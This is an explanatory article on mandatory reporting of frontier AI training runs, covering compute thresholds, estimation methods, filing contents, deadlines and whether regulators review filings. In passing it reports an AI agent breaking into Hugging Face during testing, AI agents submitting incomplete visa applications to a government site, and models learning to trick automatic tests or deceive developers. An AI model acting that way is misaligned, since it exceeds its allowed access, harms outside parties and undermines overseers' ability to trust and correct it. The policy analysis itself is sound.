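# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI training runs and compute purchases, and whether anyone reviews the filings

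## What does it mean to report a training run, and what should happen to the report?

Mandatory reporting of frontier AI training runs legally requires the companies that build the most computationally intensive AI models to tell a government authority what they are training, on what equipment, and what they know about the risks. The United States imposed such a duty by executive order in October 2023 and later withdrew the order. The European Union and California have versions in force. Under these rules, the company files a document and continues working. Filing alone does not ensure that anyone at the authority reads the document, understands it, or can act on it.

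### Training runs, compute and clusters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, computers pass data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its output. This process consists of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number in a run is its training compute.

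FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the 2023 US order applied, would take 20,000 of these chips about half a year. Newer chips are faster, but no real run holds the rated speed throughout. Some people who write about these laws confuse the two measures. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, describes the totals in US bills as operations "per second".

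No single chip could finish a frontier training run in a useful time, so developers network many AI chips into a computing cluster to work on it together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. The parts are usually together in one large data centre, because communication over distance takes time. Such a data centre can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a large supply of electricity.

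Governments monitor compute mostly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to monitor. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, whereas a chip is in one place, does one job at a time, and has an owner who can count it. There are also few companies to monitor. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that outside China most data centres able to train large models belonged to a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Because the cost of compute rises in proportion to its quantity, a rule that applies only above a high threshold leaves small firms and universities alone.

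A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, as Heim and Koessler point out, but nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users until the model exists.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. Some very large models will turn out to be harmless, some small ones will be harmful, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason for compute thresholds (amounts of compute above which a legal duty applies), because they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly. An official can therefore use a threshold to decide which company to ask, but has to find out some other way what the company is building and how risky it is.

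Outside observers can learn little about a training run. Satellite images can reveal most large data centres, but not what the chips inside are doing, and most AI developers rent their chips from someone else. The developer knows what the chips are doing and the cloud provider knows part of it, which is the reason for requiring them to report.

### Four kinds of filing

A filing is any document that a company must send to an authority. The kinds differ mainly in what sets them off.

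A developer files an advance notification before or during a training run. The 2023 US order required this for ongoing or planned work on models above its threshold. Early notice is useful because an official who hears in March about a run that ends in August has months to ask about security and testing before the model is finished.

A periodic report is due on a fixed schedule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, proposed a rule requiring such reports. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, companies would have sent quarterly notifications if they were training models or acquiring clusters above set sizes, and quarterly affirmations if they had nothing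 to report. The affirmations would have let an official tell a company with no large runs from one that forgot to file.

A risk summary describes what a company has concluded about danger. *SB 53*, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to hear about such risks, since the model may never be sold.

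Unlike the risk summary, which makes forecasts, an incident report is designed to come after an event and describe what happened. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the deadlines under the same law as 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

### Publication, licensing and testing

When a company publishes a document, anyone can read it, but no particular person receives it. The California Legislature required both publication and filing. Large developers must post on their websites a framework describing how they handle severe risks, while risk summaries and incident reports go to Cal OES and are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality lets a company write down things it would never post, such as a security weakness, but it also prevents journalists and academics from catching mistakes in the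 text. If no official reads a confidential filing, probably nobody outside the company does.

Licensing requires a company to get approval before it can proceed. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a charter that an AI company would need to operate and would have to renew every ten years. Her plan is a framework and not yet a bill.

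Some proposals fall between a report and a licence. They impose a standstill, which bars the filer from going ahead until a set period has passed or the authority has decided. A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model before its release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. An agency with too few reviewers to meet the deadline would, in effect, approve models without finishing its review.

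Government testing produces different evidence from a filing, because government staff or their contractors run the model and see what it does, instead of relying on the company's account of what it saw. US testing before release is voluntary so far. CSIS lists agreements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm overview of the new duties, reports that Congress had passed none of the proposed mandatory federal schemes by late November 2026.

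### From duty to result

Intake means receiving, logging and storing a filing without judging its content. Review means that an official reads the filing, judges whether it is complete and credible, and records a conclusion. An authority can log and store every filing without reviewing any of them, and a company may get the same receipt whether or not its filing is reviewed.

Take an invented example. Larkmoor, a company that does not exist, sends its regulator this notice in March:

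> Larkmoor will start a training run on 1 April. It will use 60,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 150 days. We expect the run to use 10²⁶ FLOP in total. In tests, our previous model showed some ability to help people grow dangerous viruses. We consider our safeguards adequate.

For this notice to have any effect, seven things have to happen, and it can get stuck at each of them.

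1. The law has to name Larkmoor as a filer. Larkmoor rents its chips. If the duty falls only on whoever owns the cluster, Larkmoor owes the regulator nothing, and the cloud company may not know what its customer is training.

2. The filing has to arrive. Larkmoor's lawyers may decide that the run falls below the threshold, or someone may simply forget. A regulator with no list of the companies it expects to hear from will not notice the gap.

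3. Someone has to log it. If the notice sits in a shared mailbox with no entry and no named official in charge of it, it may as well be lost once the person who opened it changes jobs.

4. Someone qualified has to read it. A clerk would see that the notice has a date, a chip count and a total, and would pass it. An engineer would multiply. At rated speed, 60,000 of these chips perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 150 days. Even at 40 per cent of that speed they reach about 3 × 10²⁶, three times what Larkmoor declared. Perhaps other work shares the cluster, or perhaps there is a second model that the notice leaves out. A biologist, meanwhile, would want to know what "some ability" means.

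5. Questions have to go back. The engineer needs the power to demand an answer and a date by which Larkmoor must give it. Otherwise the reply may come in September, when the run is over.

6. The reader has to record a finding. "Total does not match equipment; company says a second team uses the cluster at night; logs confirm this" is a finding. A reader who is satisfied and writes nothing down leaves the next reader with nothing to compare the next filing against.

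7. An official has to act on the finding. That could mean a security inspection, a warning to another agency, or a decision to leave Larkmoor alone, which is a perfectly good result if somebody actually decided it. The process fails here if the reader's office has no power over Larkmoor and never tells the office that has.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the government strong powers to act on reports but leaves gaps in what companies must report. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow down or shut off the system. Two representatives introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents that happen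 outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have required a report of the breach that prompted it.

California's scheme raises the question of review more directly. Its intellectual basis is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which argued for a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose information and somebody independent checks it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as that approach written into law. More than a year after the law passed, the Carnegie report still lists how to triage information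 about AI incidents among the design choices the state faces. Triage is part of review, because sorting incident reports by urgency requires reading them.

### The case for reporting, and the doubt about it

Without a reporting duty, a government depends largely on what companies choose to announce, and when. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported in September 2026 that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a model during testing may have no clear obligation under US law to disclose it, unless there is also a data breach, harm to investors or consumers, or a rule specific to its industry. Advance notice would make officials less dependent on company announcements. Sastry and colleagues add that a government cannot penalise a breach of a safety rule if it doesn't know the breach happened, and that compute figures help officials forecast which abilities each company will have in the coming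 years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a bolder claim for its 2024 proposal, calling the information "vital for ensuring" that the technology meets strict standards of safety and reliability and can withstand cyberattacks. This seems to leave out necessary steps. A report about weak security makes a model harder to steal only if someone reads the report, sees the weakness and gets the company to fix it.

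The basic doubt about reporting is that a filing protects nobody if it is merely stored. It can also do harm, because Larkmoor can truthfully tell its customers that it has informed the government about the virus tests, and legislators may assume that somebody is looking into them. Sastry and colleagues also expect a collection of such reports to be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state spies. They think reporting could assure a regulator that no excessively risky system is in development, but only if the reports are accurate and secure and are combined with other checks, such as outside audits. An authority that collects filings without reading them therefore gets very little of that assurance while still taking on the full espionage risk.

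Unread filings still have some value. Heim and Koessler write that compute thresholds serve both to inform regulators and to make companies devote resources to understanding their own risks, and Larkmoor did have to test the old model before writing about it. A dated filing can also help investigators after an accident, because it shows what the company knew and when. Both benefits probably shrink once companies realize that nobody reads their filings. "We consider our safeguards adequate" takes no effort to write, and Larkmoor can keep writing it until an official asks which safeguards it means and who tested them.

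## Which training runs should have to be reported?

Most laws use a compute threshold to decide this. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California, South Korea and the 2023 US order set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company therefore has to calculate the compute for its run, and the total depends partly on what legislators decided to count.

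### Estimating the compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token first goes through the model in a forward pass, which produces a prediction and costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. This costs about four more, so the total is roughly

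training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, uses the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold, so a company planning a run of this size would have to notify the Commission, but the run would be well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

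The second method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent, which would stretch the run to 134 days or cut it to 45. An outsider who knows only the chip count and the dates could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. The rated speed also roughly doubles when the precision of the numbers is halved, so a useful estimate needs the developer's logs.

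For a "mixture of experts" model, which is built from many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use. The hardware method handles this automatically, but it also counts anything else that ran on the same chips. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that companies report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A large gap between the figures would also give officials a reason to question the company.

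According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the European Commission's guidelines let a company use any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. This margin matters a good deal, but only near the EU threshold. A company could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

### What belongs in the total

The formula describes pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. These later phases used to be too small to affect whether a model crossed a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training compute.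 For R1, a model trained to reason step by step, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the model's training compute after pre-training.

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the computing used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." the developer applies. The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which the preamble to the AI Act ties to activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment. California differs slightly in counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

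Compute for reinforcement learning is awkward to count because the model produces its attempts in forward passes that change no parameters. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each practice move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the work. They would include both, because the practice games had little value for training any other model. California's phrase "computing for" seems broad enough to cover both.

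There is less agreement about synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. The EU preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count, whereas SB 53 does not mention it. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, since a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. A developer may also generate far more text than it keeps, and has no obvious way to work out how much compute went into the part it kept. But leaving synthetic data out would let a company get around the threshold by using a lot of compute to have a large model generate training text for a small one, then reporting only the small one's training.

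Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, raises much the same problem. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the large model uses to guide the small one during training, but not the compute used to train the large model. They would also count a model assembled from ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, as a 10²⁵ model and not a 10²⁶ one. They concede that a company could use this rule to hide compute, though they have seen no evidence that the practice would become common.

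Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the extra computation when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a new technique counts if it brought no improvement. Erben and colleagues would ignore abandoned experiments and count only the final run. The Commission's guidelines separate experiments from the main run, at least in defining a large pre-training run, which "may take place after smaller experimental training runs" (quoted in Clifford Chance, *GPAI Guidelines Insights*, 2025). That definition alone does not settle whether the experiments belong in the cumulative total. An estimate based on hardware will tend to include them unless someone subtracts them.

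A company that significantly changes another company's model becomes the provider of a new model under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If it did, and the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier has to notify the Commission too.

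For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 36 times what its fine-tuning took, so almost no customer would reach it. DeepSeek's case is more worrying, because another company could have added R1's reasoning ability to DeepSeek's base model and stayed under the one-third test if post-training took 20 per cent of R1's total compute, which is a quarter of what pre-training took.

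California's law is harder to apply to modified models. A model's total computing power includes the original training run, but a company counts as a "frontier developer" based only on the computing power it has used or intends to use itself. A firm that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly therefore seems to have nothing to report to the state.

### Does compute pick out the right runs?

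The best argument for a compute threshold is still that companies can estimate a run's total compute in advance. Steptoe reports that the Commission's AI Office expects them to do so before they start a large run. The figure is also fairly objective. Engineers with the same logs and counting rules should get similar answers, and a cloud provider could confirm the chip-hours without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues consider this kind of outside check important, citing the "widespread null compliance" that followed an earlier New York AI rule under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them.

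Compute also partly indicates what a model can do. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. But the relationship is weaker for specific tasks, and regulators mostly worry about specific tasks, such as helping someone make a weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are much more sceptical of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. They write that nothing in the research literature identifies it as a point where catastrophic risk becomes likely. Most supporters of SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It improves with more computing time per question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Within months, o3-mini,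 one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training these small models took 10²⁶ FLOP.

Larger models can break the pattern too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind well-known models, found that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked models by compute would therefore have ranked GPT-5 as the lesser concern, although its lower compute does not put it below any legal threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for regulators to rely on it so heavily.

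A fixed compute threshold can become too high as algorithms improve, because developers can train dangerous models with less compute. It can also become too low as the biggest companies spend more, because it then covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, largely to limit the AI Office's workload so that it can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The change would remove the automatic notification duty for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

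Companies also have an incentive to stay just below the threshold. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the amount Larkmoor, the invented company, declared in its notice. Larkmoor's lawyers would have a reason to look for an experiment or a batch of synthetic data to leave out of the total.

How much these faults matter depends on what a developer must do when a model crosses the threshold. A licensing requirement could delay a harmless model by months, whereas a reporting requirement involves only some paperwork, and an official can read the notice and close the file. Missing a dangerous model is therefore much worse under a reporting rule than catching a harmless one, because the authority may never hear of the model it missed. Heim and Koessler defend roughly this limited role for compute, using it to decide which models get a first look and relying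 on tests and risk assessments to decide what happens afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues, who are more critical of compute thresholds, also conclude that if governments use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an easily applied first filter.

A compute threshold used as a first filter needs a way to catch the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP.

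California has less flexibility. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opposition to SB 53 by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must still advise the Legislature each year, first by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a developer can apply a definition before training and whether outsiders can verify the result, and both are reasons to keep using compute. The Legislature would presumably have to amend the law to adopt any change.

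### Triggers based on ability, spending or revenue

The obvious alternative is to require a report whenever a model can do something people fear, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. But a model must be largely trained before it can be tested for this, so the requirement cannot provide early notice. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. Probably the most damaging objection to using this trigger in a law meant to bring out information comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who point out that a company whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

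Counting users has a similar timing problem. The Commission may consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a company learns this only after release, and a model kept for its own staff has no customers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would target companies instead. Their sample legal wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or deploys, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability. This approach would avoid having to define what counts as one model or a new version. The reports could also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its algorithms.

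A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already handle this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. They are less confident about cheap models, and accept that a law aimed at the largest spenders may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

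Bommasani and colleagues think that moment has partly arrived. They advise against basing triggers on general measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI spending would exclude the huge firm but still miss DeepSeek. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would also have missed DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of Meta's number, and at 40 per cent utilisation such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even with low-precision arithmetic.

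A reporting rule can also combine a compute threshold with a cost threshold. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, with the cost calculated at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly. On H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A run of that size would therefore no longer have been covered once the price fell below $1.44 per chip-hour, even though the resulting model would be no less dangerous.

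SB 53 uses revenue for the second condition. Any developer above 10²⁶ must report critical safety incidents, but only a "large" one must send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators had first set the figure at $100 million. Revenue is easy to check, and the condition spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of the scale of a company's training runs. A company with billions from investors and no products on sale could train a very large model and use it only in-house without having to send the state a summary, even though the summaries are meant to cover internal use.

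Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which the law covers all of a company's risky activities once the company trains a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. They note that officials would still have to define training compute. But officials would have to settle the count only once for each company, which makes the hybrid a better fit for reporting than either trigger alone. If Larkmoor trained one model above that threshold, it would also have to report on any smaller model it distilled from that one.

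## What should a report contain, and when should it be due?

The most detailed rule any government has drafted on what covered companies must report is probably section 702.7, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 under a defence production law but never made final.

### A short notice, then questions

The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), splits the report in two. A company first emails BIS a notice if it is carrying out an "applicable activity" or plans one within six months. An applicable activity is either a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or the acquisition of a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need more than 100,000 chips to exceed that speed, so Larkmoor's 60,000 would not require a notice by themselves. The proposal doesn't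 specify which details the notice must give about a run, such as its size or dates. BIS then asks for details, and the company has 30 days to answer.

The questions have to address four subjects, though BIS may add others:

- training that is under way or planned, including the physical and computer security around it
- who owns and who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protects them
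- results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company did in response
- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security.

BIS explains in its preamble that the red-team results it had in mind include those from tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to get, finds and exploits software flaws, or can copy itself.

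Notices are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Suppose Larkmoor decides in February to start its 150-day run on 1 April. Its first notice is due on 15 April, two weeks into the run. If BIS sends questions the same day, the answers arrive by 15 May, with more than 100 days of training left. BIS can then ask for clarification, which Larkmoor must provide within seven days unless it gets an extension. If a filing is incomplete, BIS must tell the company, which then has 14 days to resubmit it.

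All of these deadlines apply to the company, while BIS has no deadline for sending its questions and could send them in September, after the run. The clause on incomplete filings implies that somebody at BIS opens each filing, but not that anyone judges whether the answers are believable.

The draft also has a gap at the end of a run. According to the preamble, companies report on the quarter just past as well as on their plans, but the clause that sets the timetable mentions only plans for the next six months. Larkmoor's run ends on 28 August. If the company has nothing else planned by 15 October, it seems to need only to email BIS affirming that it has no applicable activities, which triggers no questions. On this reading, BIS might never ask for the finished model's red-team results. The gap matters less for the biggest companies, because a developer that always has another large run coming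 would get new questions each quarter.

The duty to affirm that there is nothing to report lasts for seven quarters after a notice and applies only to companies that have already sent one. If a company has never sent a notice, BIS can't tell from the filings whether it stayed below the threshold or crossed it without reporting.

BIS estimated that reporting would take all new filers a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is little work for a company that can buy 100,000 chips.

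### What to ask about

BIS's four subjects are broad enough to include almost anything, which lets a company choose what to leave out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more detailed reports. For each current or upcoming training run, developers would describe the model's architecture, the compute, how they collected and filtered the data, the human feedback they used, and the training objectives. The objectives include the reward function, the rule that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The reward function is worth requesting because a model trained to pass automatic tests may learn to trick them, and an engineer who knows the rule can ask whether anyone checked for this.

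They also ask for the evidence behind a company's conclusions. Safety results would come with the underlying code and data, and incident records would include causes and responses. Two further items would be valuable but hard to get: near misses, where harm almost happened, and cases where the company's own safety procedures failed or it did not follow them. Several authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the list comes at least partly from people who know what records a developer has.

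Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, focuses on how far AI systems are taking over the work of building their successors, a topic BIS did not mention. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would require quarterly filings on this. ARI argues that automated research could speed up every other risk until safety standards cannot keep pace, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Companies also hold the evidence for or against runaway progress, and they have reasons to keep it private.

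In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues usefully distinguish between what AI can automate and what a company has automated. One company might have a model that can run experiments alone but use it only as an assistant, while another might give a weaker model far more work than it can manage. The first company would look more worrying on a test score, and officials would notice the second only if they asked how it actually uses its model.

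### Before, during or after training

Before training, a company can report its planned compute, equipment, dates and security measures. During training, it can test saved copies of the unfinished model and report any surprises. It knows the total compute used and the final model's abilities only at the end.

If an early filing shows that the weights will be badly protected, Larkmoor can fix this before there is anything worth stealing. But early filings can be inaccurate because plans change, and a duty that depends on having a plan gives a company a reason to delay writing one down. A filing after training is more accurate, but by then the company has spent the money and wants to use the model.

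It makes sense to ask for the same figures twice, first in an early forecast and again in the final filing. If a developer forecasts 10²⁶ FLOP and later reports 3 × 10²⁶, an official can ask what changed and will trust the next forecast a little less.

### Fixed dates or events

With fixed dates, an official knows when to expect a filing and can call if it doesn't come. The authority can also plan its staffing around four busy periods a year. The drawback is delay. If Larkmoor decides on 16 April to triple the size of its run, section 702.7 doesn't require it to report the change until 15 July.

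Filings triggered by events are faster, but the company decides whether an event has happened, and a regulator that receives no filing may not know whether nothing went wrong or something went unreported. ARI would require both regular and event-triggered filings, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for listed companies, which must file quarterly reports and give prompt notice of major events. An AI developer would have four business days after discovering a "material" change in how far it has automated its research. ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which would probably have to set a numerical threshold for "material". Otherwise a company whose automation rises by 3 percentage points a month could report no material change all year.

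The definitions can miss incidents such as a recent one involving Anthropic. Its AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads a federal task force on AI, cited the episode as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting. His recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

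A law on severe incidents might not have caught this. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee, defines a critical safety incident as tampering with or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A lawyer could argue either way about whether half-finished visa forms amount to loss of control. It would be clearer that they belonged in a quarterly report with a box for near misses.

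### Models that stay inside the company

Section 702.7 applies to training, so it covers models a company never sells as well as those it releases. But none of its four subjects covers how the company's own staff use the model. Later proposals do address internal use. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce summarising catastrophic risks from such use. They also say the trigger in the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover an in-house model that has shown, without being prompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

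The best reason for reports to cover internal use is that a filing due at release would come after staff, or other AI systems, had already been using the model for months. ARI points to evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before their public release.

ARI would build its quarterly filing on measures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies could supplement these with their own estimates, for example of how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person examined, but that share alone doesn't show whether reviewers had enough time. Suppose AI systems at Larkmoor make 40,000 changes to its code each week and staff examine 5 per cent of them, or 2,000. Ten reviewers working five eight-hour days would each have to examine 40 changes a day,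 which leaves 12 minutes for each change if they do nothing else. Whether that is enough depends on the changes, so ARI also wants companies to report whether the volume and speed of the work still let a supervisor make a real assessment.

### Boxes, free text and a signature

Free text lets a company describe something nobody thought to ask about, but also write a page without giving a single number. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee found that US listed companies' statements about AI were "uneven and inconsistent", and partly blamed the lack of an agreed definition, according to Mondaq's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee cited figures showing that 60 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, saw AI as a material risk, but only 40 per cent disclosed anything about it.

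Fixed fields with units let reviewers compare a filing with the company's previous one and with those of other companies, but the fields can go out of date. BIS avoided this by leaving the form of the answers to instructions it would send after each notice, but that gives a company little idea what records to keep. ARI's solution seems better. Congress would write broad categories into law, and the regulator would set the measurement rules and change them as the technology changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official "may" prescribe formats but does not have to, so reports could arrive before there is a standard form.

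Section 702.7 doesn't name an officer who must sign. ARI would have every developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, though not specifically for the quarterly filings. In the SEC system that ARI uses as its model, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly report. An executive who could face a penalty will probably ask the engineers for proof before signing, though the figures could still be wrong.

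An officer's signature helps only if the officer is signing for facts. ARI would penalise "knowingly false statements", but nobody could easily prove that Larkmoor's "We consider our safeguards adequate" was one. "Our testers completed 38 of 60 tasks" could be checked against the test records. ARI would also protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never punish a company merely for making a truthful disclosure. Without some protection of this kind, companies asked to report near misses are likely to report very few.

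### Who gets to read it

BIS would have kept everything confidential. The law behind its proposal forbids publication unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence. Kolt and colleagues would instead decide who sees each type of information. Only governments would see details of training and deployment. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, outside experts and other developers. A developer would have to contribute its own information to receive anyone else's. Kolt and colleagues admit that sorting the information is difficult, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

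ARI would also keep its filings confidential, but with public summaries in one category (safety, evaluation and oversight) and an annual public report combining the companies' data. Fist and colleagues favour publishing much more. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the general technical facts already, so publishing them would give little away. Even so, they would have Congress require publication only of information about managing risk, and would rely on persuasion to get the science published. Anthropic's draft bill, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, would similarly require developers to tell the public what their testing found, and to accept independent evaluation.

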